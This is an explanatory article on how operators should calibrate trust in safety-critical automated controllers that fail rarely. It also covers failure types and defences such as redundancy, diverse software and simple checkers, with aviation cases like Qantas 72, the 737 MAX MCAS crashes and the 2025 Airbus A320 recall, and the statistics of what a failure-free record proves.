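# Appropriate trust in automated control systems that fail rarely but unpredictably

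## What appropriate trust means when failures are rare

Software controls many processes that can injure or kill people when they go wrong. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, a stability controller brakes individual wheels when a car skids, and an infusion pump meters a drug into a patient's vein. Some of these systems work for years and then fail without warning, so someone has to decide beforehand how far to rely on them. Psychologists have studied that decision for more than fifty years, at first because of aircraft accidents, as Wickens recounts in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*. The *controller* is the software and hardware that performs the safety-critical function. The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises it, such as a pilot, driver or nurse.

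### Trust and reliance

Many researchers take their definitions from Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, a review that covers trust between people as well as trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and an operator relies on a controller by leaving it in charge, and relies on it less by checking or overriding it. They connect the two with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on.

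How much people use automation is poor evidence of how much they trust it. According to Wickens, the correlation between trust and dependence on automation is positive but often low. People who enjoy a task will do it by hand even though they trust the automation, and people with a heavy workload or a company rule to follow will use automation they distrust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, thought poorly of AI answers but used them heavily, partly because they could ask in private without anyone judging them.

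Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described the main ways reliance goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on a controller where it does not perform well enough, and *disuse* is rejecting it where it performs well enough. Lee and See give examples of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

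### Ten thousand machines

Rare failures put the operator in an awkward position, as an invented example shows. A manufacturer installs the same controller in 10,000 machines. Each machine runs 500 hours a year, always with the same operator, and the controller fails dangerously once per million hours on average.

The fleet runs 5 million hours a year and has one dangerous failure per million hours, or about five a year. An operator who works 500 hours a year would encounter one every 1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 years on average. A 30-year career comes to 15,000 hours, or 0.015 expected failures, and the chance of encountering at least one is $1 - e^{-0.015}$, about 1.5%. If all 10,000 operators stayed for 30 years, all but about 150 would retire without encountering a dangerous failure.

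Nobody in either group could work out the failure rate from personal experience. The 9,850 have seen no failures, and an operator among the 150 has typically seen one in 15,000 hours, which at face value is a rate 67 times too high. Lee and See report findings that would move both groups' trust further from what the failure rate warrants. People tend to base their trust on the worst behaviour they have seen from a system, and those who expected perfection may stop using automation once they find a flaw. But operators monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if occasional faults occur. Checking a reliable controller less than its failures warrant is usually called *complacency*. Wickens shows the gap between the actual failure rate and individual experience on a chart of trust against reliability, where a failure occurs at a rate of 0.1% in the population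 but "never" for the typical individual user.

A quiet career does not even separate a good controller from a much worse one. If the controller failed ten times as often, once per 100,000 hours, about 86% of operators would still finish 30 years without a failure, against 98.5% for the better one. Experience cannot set this operator's trust. The evidence has to come from other people: those who analysed the design, those who tested it, and those who collect failure reports from the fleet. (How much a failure-free record can prove, even for a whole fleet, is a separate statistical matter.)

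"Unpredictable" here means unpredictable to the operator, though the cause may be perfectly regular. For example, a controller might mishandle a sensor reading that arrives in the same millisecond that an internal counter resets. An engineer who recreates that coincidence on a test bench will get the failure every time. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, dispute the view that because software is deterministic, statistics cannot describe its failures. They point out that determinism and predictability are different properties. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that engineers need probabilities for design faults, just as they do for random ones, because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next occur.

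A failure rate therefore depends on both the software and how people use it. Moving the machines to a place where the triggering input is more common raises the rate, even though the code stays the same.

### When trust is appropriate

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. By this definition, the operator in the example should learn that the controller fails once per million hours and trust it accordingly. This is a reasonable start, but the figure is an average, and the failure rate in the operator's own conditions may differ from it.

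Suppose that all five of the year's failures happen in hard frost, and that frost makes up 1% of the fleet's hours. The failure rate over those 50,000 hours is then one per 10,000, a hundred times the average. An operator in a cold store, who works in frost all year, should expect a failure every 20 years and has about a 78% chance of having one in a career. The failure rate outside frost is zero, so an operator in a warm country has no chance of having one. An operator with the average share of frost should trust the controller for 495 hours a year and watch it closely for the other five.

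Lee and See name three properties of trust that this requires. Trust has high *temporal specificity* if it changes with the controller's capability from moment to moment, and high *functional specificity* if it attaches to a particular function or mode instead of the whole machine. It has good *resolution* if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* with the extreme case of a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation shows users the pattern, they can trust the model on the inputs where it tends to be right, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

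A person can also trust a system the right amount for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and note that either can exist without the other. Benk and Sokol (2026) draw on that work in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, where they describe trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it.

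Two operators may trust the frost-prone controller to the same, correct degree, one because of its test results and the other because of its attractive display. If the next software version is ten times worse, new test results can change the first operator's mind, but the second will trust it as much as before because the display is still attractive. Appearance does affect trust in practice. Lee and See collect studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website, and in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Thirty years without a failure are only a slightly better basis for trust than an attractive display, because most operators would also have seen no failures in that time from a controller ten times as dangerous.

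What could cause trust in the proper way? Lee and See sort the information into three kinds.

- *Performance* is what the automation does, now and in the past: its reliability, its predictability, its ability to reach the operator's goals.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended.

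In the example, the operator has almost no performance information of their own, so performance information from the fleet takes its place. An engineer who looks for the weakness in frost could find it from process information before anyone gets hurt. Purpose information would show whether the designers meant the machine for a cold store; the conditions for which they designed and tested it are its *operating domain*. Lee and See add that trust with several bases holds up better than trust with only one, and that a simpler, less capable controller may sometimes be the better choice because operators can understand it.

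Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, object that matching trust to capability leaves out half of the decision, which is what happens if the person does not use the system. Their example is a driver who judges a navigation system accurately but still follows it when he shouldn't, because he underrates his own knowledge of the roads. The objection is right, and it matters for dangerous machines. A controller's rate of one dangerous event per million hours is not enough to decide whether to use it without the rate for operators working by hand. If they caused one per 100,000 hours, switching off the controller across the fleet would replace five such events a year with fifty. If they caused one per 10 million hours, the controller would be more dangerous than the operators.

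### What studies of trust have measured

These distinctions are hard to measure. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. Studies have used how often a person follows an AI system's predictions as a sign of both. A typical experiment varies how good the system is and records how much people rely on it. With this design, researchers cannot distinguish an operator who trusts the system from one who is too busy to question its predictions.

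*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, regardless of whether its advice was correct. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only whether people end up accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so a person who already knew the answer gets credit for relying well. Another ten tested judgement better by recording the person's own answer first, then scoring only the cases in which the advice differed from it and one of the two was right. Still, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and all of them studied advice that a person accepts or rejects case by case, rather than a controller that acts by itself.

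Questionnaires are also an imperfect way to measure appropriate trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay participants rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions, how trustworthy it was, and how likely it was to be accurate. The three ratings correlated at .87 to .93, so participants seem to have barely distinguished between the questions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the competent use of generative AI, concludes that a trust score, high or low, cannot establish good judgement. Good judgement depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the person's action fits the risk.

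Rare failures make all this harder. If a hundred participants each spent ten hours with the controller from the example, there would be a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure in those 1,000 hours. Experimenters therefore have to make their systems fail far more often, and people may well behave differently as a result.

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. By that standard, an operator who leaves the controller in charge during its one failure in a million hours has over-relied on it, even if the display showed no sign of a fault. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad. Their standard is more useful for rare failures because it lets us judge a way of working over many hours without blaming the operator for failing to foresee a fault.

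Benk and Sokol also argue that trust calibration suits only well-defined problems, with known possible states and outcomes, and that researchers have stretched it to open-ended decisions where nobody can say what a correct answer would be. This objection probably matters little here, because there is a definite answer to whether a brake controller has applied the brakes, at least inside its operating domain.

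### Who decides what

The operator is one of several people who decide how far to rely on a controller, and usually knows the least about its failure rate. Industries divide these decisions differently, but what each party can observe suggests a rough division.

| Who | What they can see | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | The code, the tests, the known faults | What the controller does, its operating domain, what the display shows |
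| Assessor, independent of the designer | The designer's evidence and any fleet record | Whether the evidence supports the claimed failure rate |
| Employer | Its own machines | Whether to use the controller, and what operators must do with it |
| Operator | One machine, in today's conditions | When to leave it in charge, check it, override it or stop |
| Regulator | Failure reports from every employer, if the rules require them | Whether the controller may enter service and stay there |

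A firm with 20 of the machines would see one dangerous failure a century, so its managers know hardly more about such failures than its operators do. Yet managers can order operators to use a system, so they decide much of what looks like the operator's reliance. Parasuraman and Riley call it *abuse* when designers automate a function and managers install it without due regard for how people will perform, so that the operator's job becomes whatever is left over. They argue that such abuse promotes both misuse and disuse.

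Only the operator can see what is happening now. An assessor may have established that frost is dangerous, for example, but it is the operator who sees that it is freezing. So the general level of trust should come from the designer, the assessor and the fleet record, and the operator should adjust it to the day's conditions.

When failures are rare, appropriate trust means trusting other people's work, as people ordinarily do. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing anything about the particular engineer. They also warn that this trust can collapse when a situation departs from the normal. Wickens points out that people learn more robustly from experience than from description. This is a problem for an operator who has gone thirty years without seeing a failure, because that experience may outweigh a printed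 failure rate.

Only someone with all five of the year's reports could see the frost pattern. In the example, those reports would probably come from five different employers, none of which had seen the controller fail before.

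## Listing the ways a control system can fail and the defence against each

A failure rate such as one per million hours combines failures that have little in common. A dead memory chip, a programming mistake and a pilot who misreads a display can all cause the same accident. A spare computer protects against the dead chip, but it runs the same program, so it repeats the programming mistake. It also doesn't stop a pilot from misreading a display. Judging a controller therefore requires listing what could go wrong with it and which defence would catch each failure.

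### Random hardware faults

Hardware wears out, overheats and works loose, at different times in different machines. Some of these faults are permanent. Others last an instant, as when a charged particle from space flips one bit of memory. If a byte holds the number 16, which is 00010000 in binary, flipping its leading bit turns it into 144. The flip doesn't damage the chip, so an engineer who examines the computer afterwards may find nothing wrong.

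Designers protect memory with error-correcting codes. The chip stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, and a circuit uses them to repair any single flipped bit and detect any two.

The defence against a processor that freezes is a *watchdog*, a separate timer that the software must keep resetting. For example, a brake controller's program might run every 10 milliseconds and reset the timer at the end of each run. If the program stalls, the timer reaches its limit, say 50 milliseconds, and restarts the processor or shuts the machine down. A watchdog detects only that the program has stopped, so it misses a processor that calculates the wrong brake pressure on schedule. It can also miss a stalled calculation if the programmer has put the reset in a separate routine that keeps running. To catch wrong answers, designers need something to compare them with, usually a second computer.

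### Software design faults

Software does not wear out, but a design fault is in every copy from the first day and has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Testers cannot try all the combinations. A controller that reads three 16-bit sensor values has $2^{48}$ possible inputs, about 280 trillion, and trying each one at a million tests per second would take nearly nine years. A fourth sensor would increase that to more than half a million years. Many faults also depend on the order and timing of the inputs, which increases the number of cases further.

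Qantas flight 72 had a fault of this kind. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330, flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down over Western Australia and threw unbelted people around the cabin. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to RealKM's *Are the claims of “psycho automation” in regard to Qantas flight QF72* (2017).

The trouble began when one of the aircraft's three air data units sent some of its numbers under the wrong label, so the flight-control computers received momentary false values of the *angle of attack* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, *Framing Automation and Human Error*, 2024). This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift, so the computers push the nose down when they read a dangerously high value.

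The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report on the accident describes the computers' defence against false values. The computers compared the values from the three units, and when one value jumped away from the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with any single spike. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it as genuine. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the aircraft types that shared the design.

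Van Paassen and colleagues call this a combination of a basic error and a failure in algorithm design. The mislabelled data came from one faulty unit on one aircraft, but every aircraft with the same software had the gap in the algorithm. A bench test that fed in pairs of spikes at every spacing from zero to two seconds would have found this gap, but someone first had to think of testing pairs. Engineers cannot anticipate every fault, so they also want defences that work against unforeseen ones, such as a second program written by a different team or a separate checker.

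### False sensor data

A controller may do exactly what its designers intended in response to a reading that is wrong. The best-known example is MCAS, a function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to compensate for stability problems by trimming the nose down when the aircraft was in or near a stall. MCAS acted when three conditions held at once:

- the angle of attack was above a threshold,
- the autopilot was off, and
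- the flaps were fully retracted.

As van Paassen and colleagues describe the original version, it then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this while the conditions lasted. A false reading from a single sensor could therefore push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

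Designers defend against false readings with *plausibility checks*. The simplest checks reject a value that is outside the physically possible range or that changes faster than the real quantity could. Better ones compare a sensor's reading with that of a duplicate sensor, or with a value inferred from other instruments. On both MCAS flights, the faulty sensor indicated a high angle of attack from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who watched this signal and knew that MCAS was there to correct stalls would have concluded that the sensor had failed. The software was not programmed with this information about its purpose.

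Boeing revised MCAS so that it acts only when the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once until the high reading has cleared. Comparing two sensors cannot show which is wrong, so the revised MCAS does nothing when they disagree. The threshold is a compromise, because an error of five degrees still passes, but a much tighter limit would switch MCAS off whenever two healthy sensors differed slightly.

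### Outside the operating domain, or in the wrong mode

A control system can fail even when every reading is accurate and every component works, because it encounters conditions its designers never considered. When a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, a device that opens the cockpit door on a loss of cabin pressure apparently worked as intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Van Paassen and colleagues use the incident to show how designers depend on the scenarios they imagine. They contrast a lift, which moves in a shaft its builders keep clear and stops at a fixed number of floors, with a car in street traffic, where nobody can list everything it might encounter.

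Self-tests don't detect such cases, because nothing has broken. The defence is to write down the operating domain, measure whether the machine is inside it, and, when it isn't, keep it from starting or have it hand over control in good time. For the earlier example of a controller that failed only in frost, a thermometer would be enough once somebody knew that frost mattered. Other boundaries, such as an unusual road layout or a patient with a rare condition, are much harder to measure.

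In the last kind of failure, the operator is mistaken about which mode the controller is in. A *mode* is a setting that changes what the controller does with the same inputs. On some airliners, dialling 3.3 into the autopilot can mean a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet per minute, depending on the mode. At 150 knots, the angle gives a little under 900 feet per minute, so a pilot who wants the angle but is in the other mode descends almost four times as fast as intended. Van Paassen and colleagues say such confusion is common in cockpits because there are many modes and the automation switches between them under complicated conditions, often by itself.

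The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* was partly a case of mode confusion. The ship's satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, and the only sign was a few small letters on a display. For the crew this was close to a *silent failure*, one that the controller does not report. Designers can reduce mode confusion by having fewer modes, making the current one obvious, and blocking changes that make no sense in the circumstances. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled near Amsterdam after a false height reading put its automatic throttle into the mode for the last moments before touchdown. The throttle cut the power while the autopilot held the aircraft on its descent path. Other instruments could have shown that the aircraft was still far too high to be landing.

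### Three classes and their critics

The Turkish accident involved a bad sensor, a wrong mode and two automatic systems working against each other, so it is hard to say which item on the list it belongs to. Skraaning and Jamieson offered a different way of sorting failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023). They were concerned that researchers defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and so were unclear about which failures they could use to test people's responses (a problem for the dispute over whether automation makes those responses worse). They proposed three classes:

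- *Elementary* failures are isolated failures of the automation or its components.
- *Systemic* failures arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes their aviation examples, in which the automation worked as designed but received inaccurate data from another part that had failed.
- *Human-automation interaction breakdowns* are failures in the dealings between the operator and the automation.

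Skraaning and Jamieson put human and organisational slips in a separate category outside these three.

One objection is that the classes mix causes with effects. "Elementary" and "systemic" describe where the trouble started, while "interaction breakdown" describes an effect on the operator, which may result from an elementary or systemic failure. The 737 MAX accidents fit all three classes. A sensor failed, the logic acted on its false data, and the pilots faced behaviour they did not expect and could not easily interpret.

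Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that the taxonomy may count an operator's misunderstanding of the automation as a human slip due to poor training, even though the interface may have been so badly designed that nobody could learn it on the job. She recommends labels that can overlap instead of mutually exclusive columns. She also warns that the wording steers investigations. People inspect the technology when they read "automation failure" and the operator when they read "human performance challenges", while the organisation that skipped a test may escape attention. Cooke similarly argues for bringing human slips back into the taxonomy, since a misleading product name or training that lags behind software updates can cause them.

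Van Paassen and colleagues think the taxonomy sorts failures by visible symptoms, and instead propose four classes based on mechanism. *Basic* failures are faults in hardware, sensors or data. *Design* failures occur when automation works as programmed but against the user's goals or in conditions the designers did not foresee. *Coordination* failures come from automation that people cannot observe, understand or control well enough, and *systemic* failures come from interactions between several functions. These classes are closer to what a designer needs, but an accident can still fall into several of them, as Qantas 72 does in their account.

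A cleaner solution is to record causes and effects separately. Thierauf and Scheutz did this in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, using reports from about 450 deployments of Sentry, an underwater robot. They distinguished the cause of each failure, the conditions in which it occurred and its effect on the robot's operation. For Qantas 72, the causes were a faulty data unit and a gap in an algorithm, the condition was two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the effect was a nose-down command. The cause matters most for choosing a defence, because the defence has to act on the cause or on something between it and the effect. Pilot trainers may care more about effects, because a pilot has to respond to a pitching aircraft before anyone knows why it pitched.

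### Redundancy and shared causes

The standard defence against a fault in one channel (a complete set of the parts needed to do the job) is to install another. If the two channels disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right, so the comparison helps only when the machine can stop or do without the function. With three channels, a *voter* can take the majority result or, for measurements, the middle value. If three sensors read 4, 5 and 40 degrees, the voter uses 5, and the faulty sensor has no influence. But if ice jams two of them at 40 degrees, the voter uses 40 and discards the only good reading.

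A shared cause such as this ice does more damage than one might expect. An emergency shutdown system might have two channels, either of which can stop the plant by itself. If each channel fails on one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the plant has to stop) and the failures are independent, both channels will fail together on one demand in 100 million ($10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$).

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. These alone have a probability of $0.1 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-5}$. The remaining failures coincide by chance with a probability of $(0.9 \times 10^{-4})^2$, or less than $10^{-8}$, which hardly matters. With $p$ for the failure probability of one channel and $\beta$ for the share of its failures that have a common cause, the probability that both fail is

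$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both channels fail, per demand | Improvement over one channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 times |
| 1% | about $10^{-6}$ | about 100 times |
| 10% | about $10^{-5}$ | about 10 times |
| All | $10^{-4}$ | none |

So the second channel makes the system ten times safer in this example, rather than ten thousand times. A third channel open to the same common cause would leave the result at about $10^{-5}$. If the shared fraction stayed at a tenth, making each channel ten times more reliable would improve the pair only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent channels. A claim that redundant channels almost never fail together therefore depends mostly on $\beta$, and readers should ask where that number came from.

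Possible common causes include a shared power supply, a flood, and a technician who makes the same calibration mistake twice. Identical software is the extreme case. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that all four generator control units on a Boeing 787 could shut down at once if they ran continuously for 248 days. A counter of hundredths of a second overflows after that long if its limit is $2^{31}$. A fifth unit with the same software would not have prevented the shutdown, but restarting the units before they reach 248 days does.

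A common cause can also disable the human backup. Boeing expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure by following the checklist for runaway trim. But according to van Paassen and colleagues, the computers used the same false angle-of-attack reading to correct the captain's instruments, which then showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and a speed 13 knots too low. The false reading also set off a low-airspeed warning and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and the mismatch in speeds triggered another warning. By the time MCAS moved the trim, the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by the chance that a pilot with no other problems to handle misses runaway trim would have badly underestimated the risk.

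### Independent programmers, similar mistakes

One defence against identical programs failing together is to have separate teams write different programs to the same specification and let the programs vote. How well this works depends on whether the programs fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two US universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases.

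If the programs had failed independently at those individual rates, two or more would have failed together in roughly 125 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake without any contact. Several, for instance, compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong at the limited precision the specification required.

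In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical reason to expect this. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even when their programmers work separately. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a typical program fails on 1% of the hard ones, and that it never fails on the rest. Its overall failure probability is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$. The probability that two such programs both fail is $0.01 \times 0.01^2 = 10^{-6}$, a hundred times the $10^{-8}$ expected if their failures were independent. In general, the probability of a joint failure exceeds the independent figure by the variance in failure probability across inputs.

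Some supporters of the method objected that Knight and Leveson had used students, and that a stricter development process would have produced fewer shared faults. They may well be right, but some inputs would still be harder than others. Diversity still helped. In a later analysis of the same programs, groups of three that voted failed less than a tenth as often as the average single program, though the improvement would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Diverse designs are worth having for a dangerous machine, but nobody should multiply their failure probabilities together.

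Voting between different programs can also detect a disagreement when neither program has a fault. Two correct programs may calculate the same quantity as 99.9999 and 100.0001 because they round differently. If the rule is to act at 100, only the second program acts.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

A second full controller is expensive, and it must handle the same hard inputs as the first. A *checker* is a separate component that tests whether the controller's output is safe and can block it. Its task is easier because it doesn't have to work out the best output. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a widely used version in which a complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple backup controller could still return it to a safe state.

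Suppose a warehouse cart controlled by a complex route planner travels at 4 metres per second. Its brakes take a quarter of a second to act and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The cart covers 1 metre before the brakes act and $4^2/(2 \times 2) = 4$ metres while they work, so it needs 5 metres to stop. In each cycle, the planner sends a proposed command to a checker, which calculates the stopping distance at the present speed. If that distance plus a small margin is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, the command goes through. Otherwise, the checker cuts the motor and applies the brakes.

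The checker takes a few lines of code, which an engineer can test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct. It works against planner faults nobody has imagined, because the reason the planner produced a path into a shelf does not matter. The same idea is attractive for components that engineers train from data instead of programming.

The value of a checker depends on its *coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that it catches in time. If the planner produces ten dangerous commands per million hours and the checker has 99% coverage, 0.1 per million hours remain. Coverage depends partly on how often the checker runs. If it ran only once a second, the cart could travel another 4 metres before the checker detected a problem, and the brakes might then be too late to prevent a collision.

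Counting only one kind of failure makes it easy to overestimate a checker's coverage. Suppose that out of every 100 dangerous failures of the cart, 80 come from the planner and 20 from a distance sensor that reads too high. The checker catches 99% of the planner's failures, or 79.2. If it uses the same distance sensor, it catches none of the other 20, so its overall coverage is 79.2%, and 20.8 failures in every 100 get through. The 99% figure would be accurate for planner failures but a poor guide to the cart's safety. Making the checker perfect against planner failures would still let 20 through, while giving it a separate sensor that exposes 90% of the false distances would reduce the total to 2.8.

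A checker so strict that it stops the cart ten times a day for no good reason will tempt the staff to bypass it, and then it catches no bad commands. A fault in the checker may also go unnoticed for years because it matters only when the planner fails too, so maintenance staff have to test the checker regularly with deliberately bad commands.

When the checker blocks a command, what it does next depends on whether the machine has a *safe state*, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm. A warehouse cart is safe standing still, and a factory press is safe with the power off. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger, and an infusion pump that stops may deprive a patient of a drug that keeps them alive. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of standing still, so it needs something to keep flying it, such as another computer, a simpler control program or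 the pilot.

The pilot is not always the best backup. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of the digital controllers that keep aircraft engines within their speed and temperature limits. These controllers are so reliable, and their task so well defined, that direct manual control by the pilots could not meaningfully improve safety. A second automatic channel is a better backup for such a function, provided that the two channels do not share too many causes of failure.

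### The Airbus recall of 2025

In late 2025 Airbus and its regulators had to judge a redundant controller from a single event. On 30 October a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down without a command from the pilots and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The crew diverted to Tampa.

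The suspected cause was a fault in one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue's fault report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, named the second ELAC as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, in which the French accident investigation agency BEA relays early information from the US, says that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. If so, the aircraft pitched down during the change of computers that redundancy makes possible. A backup limits how long a failure lasts, but the aircraft can still injure people before the backup has full control.

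On 28 November Airbus told airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), an emergency order issued the same day by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, identified the earlier L103+ as the serviceable version. Airlines had to switch from L104 to L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight, except for short ferry flights without passengers. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The fix for newer aircraft was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Older aircraft needed new hardware.

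The regulators issued an order on this scale after a loss of 100 feet because of what the same fault could do on another flight. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear, and that the aircraft might then be unable to continue flying and land safely. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft covered by its order might need the change, at three hours' labour ($255) each, plus parts of unknown cost. Given that hazard, it was reasonable to act before the investigators had established the cause, and doing so was cheap because Airbus had an earlier software version to return to.

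If the solar flare explanation is right, the case combines two kinds of failure that engineers often treat separately. Radiation corrupts data at random, and the software design determines whether corrupted data can move the elevator. The two ELACs on an aircraft would also be less independent than they look, because a flare raises the chance of corruption in both at once, and if both run L104 they have the same weakness.

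But the explanation is not settled. NTSB Reports describes a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in August 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order on 8 July, does not mention radiation either, and again calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It kept the ban on the affected units, allowed airlines to fit suitable ELACs other than L103+, and required flight manual changes for the affected aircraft.

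## Working out what a failure-free record shows

A list of failures and defences shows where a controller is weak, but not how often a dangerous failure will get past the defences. For that, an assessor needs a record of the controller in operation. Manufacturers most like to present a record of many hours without a dangerous failure, and an assessor can work out most of what it proves with arithmetic.

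### From clean hours to a failure rate

Suppose that a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high rates. To put a limit on the rate, the assessor finds the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

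$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}.$$

If a system has run for $t$ hours without a failure, engineers say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than $3/t$, because at any higher rate the chance of such a record would have been below 5%. For 99% confidence, the limit is $4.6/t$. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, $t$ is the number of demands. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, compares these figures with the levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The strictest level requires a rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour, which takes 300 million hours without a failure to show at 95% confidence and 460 million at 99%.

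The fleet in the earlier example has 10,000 machines and runs 5 million hours a year, and its controller's true failure rate is one per million hours.

| Clean period | Hours | Highest rate per hour, at 95% confidence | Chance that this controller gets through it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operator's 30-year career | 15,000 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 98.5% |
| Fleet, one quarter | 1.25 million | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 29% |
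| Fleet, one year | 5 million | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.7% |
| Fleet, 60 years | 300 million | $10^{-8}$ | practically none |

This controller would often get through its first quarter without a failure by chance, and a quarter is too short to support a claim of one failure per million hours. A failure-free year would be long enough. Showing a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour would take 60 failure-free fleet-years, which is probably longer than anyone will keep the machines.

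The test is also hard for good controllers to pass. A manufacturer who wants to claim a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour needs 3 million failure-free hours. A controller that fails at exactly that rate has a 5% chance of passing, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. To pass 95% of the time, a controller has to be nearly 60 times better than the claim. A manufacturer can still support the claim after one failure, but this would take 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million, because the limit with one failure is about $4.7/t$.

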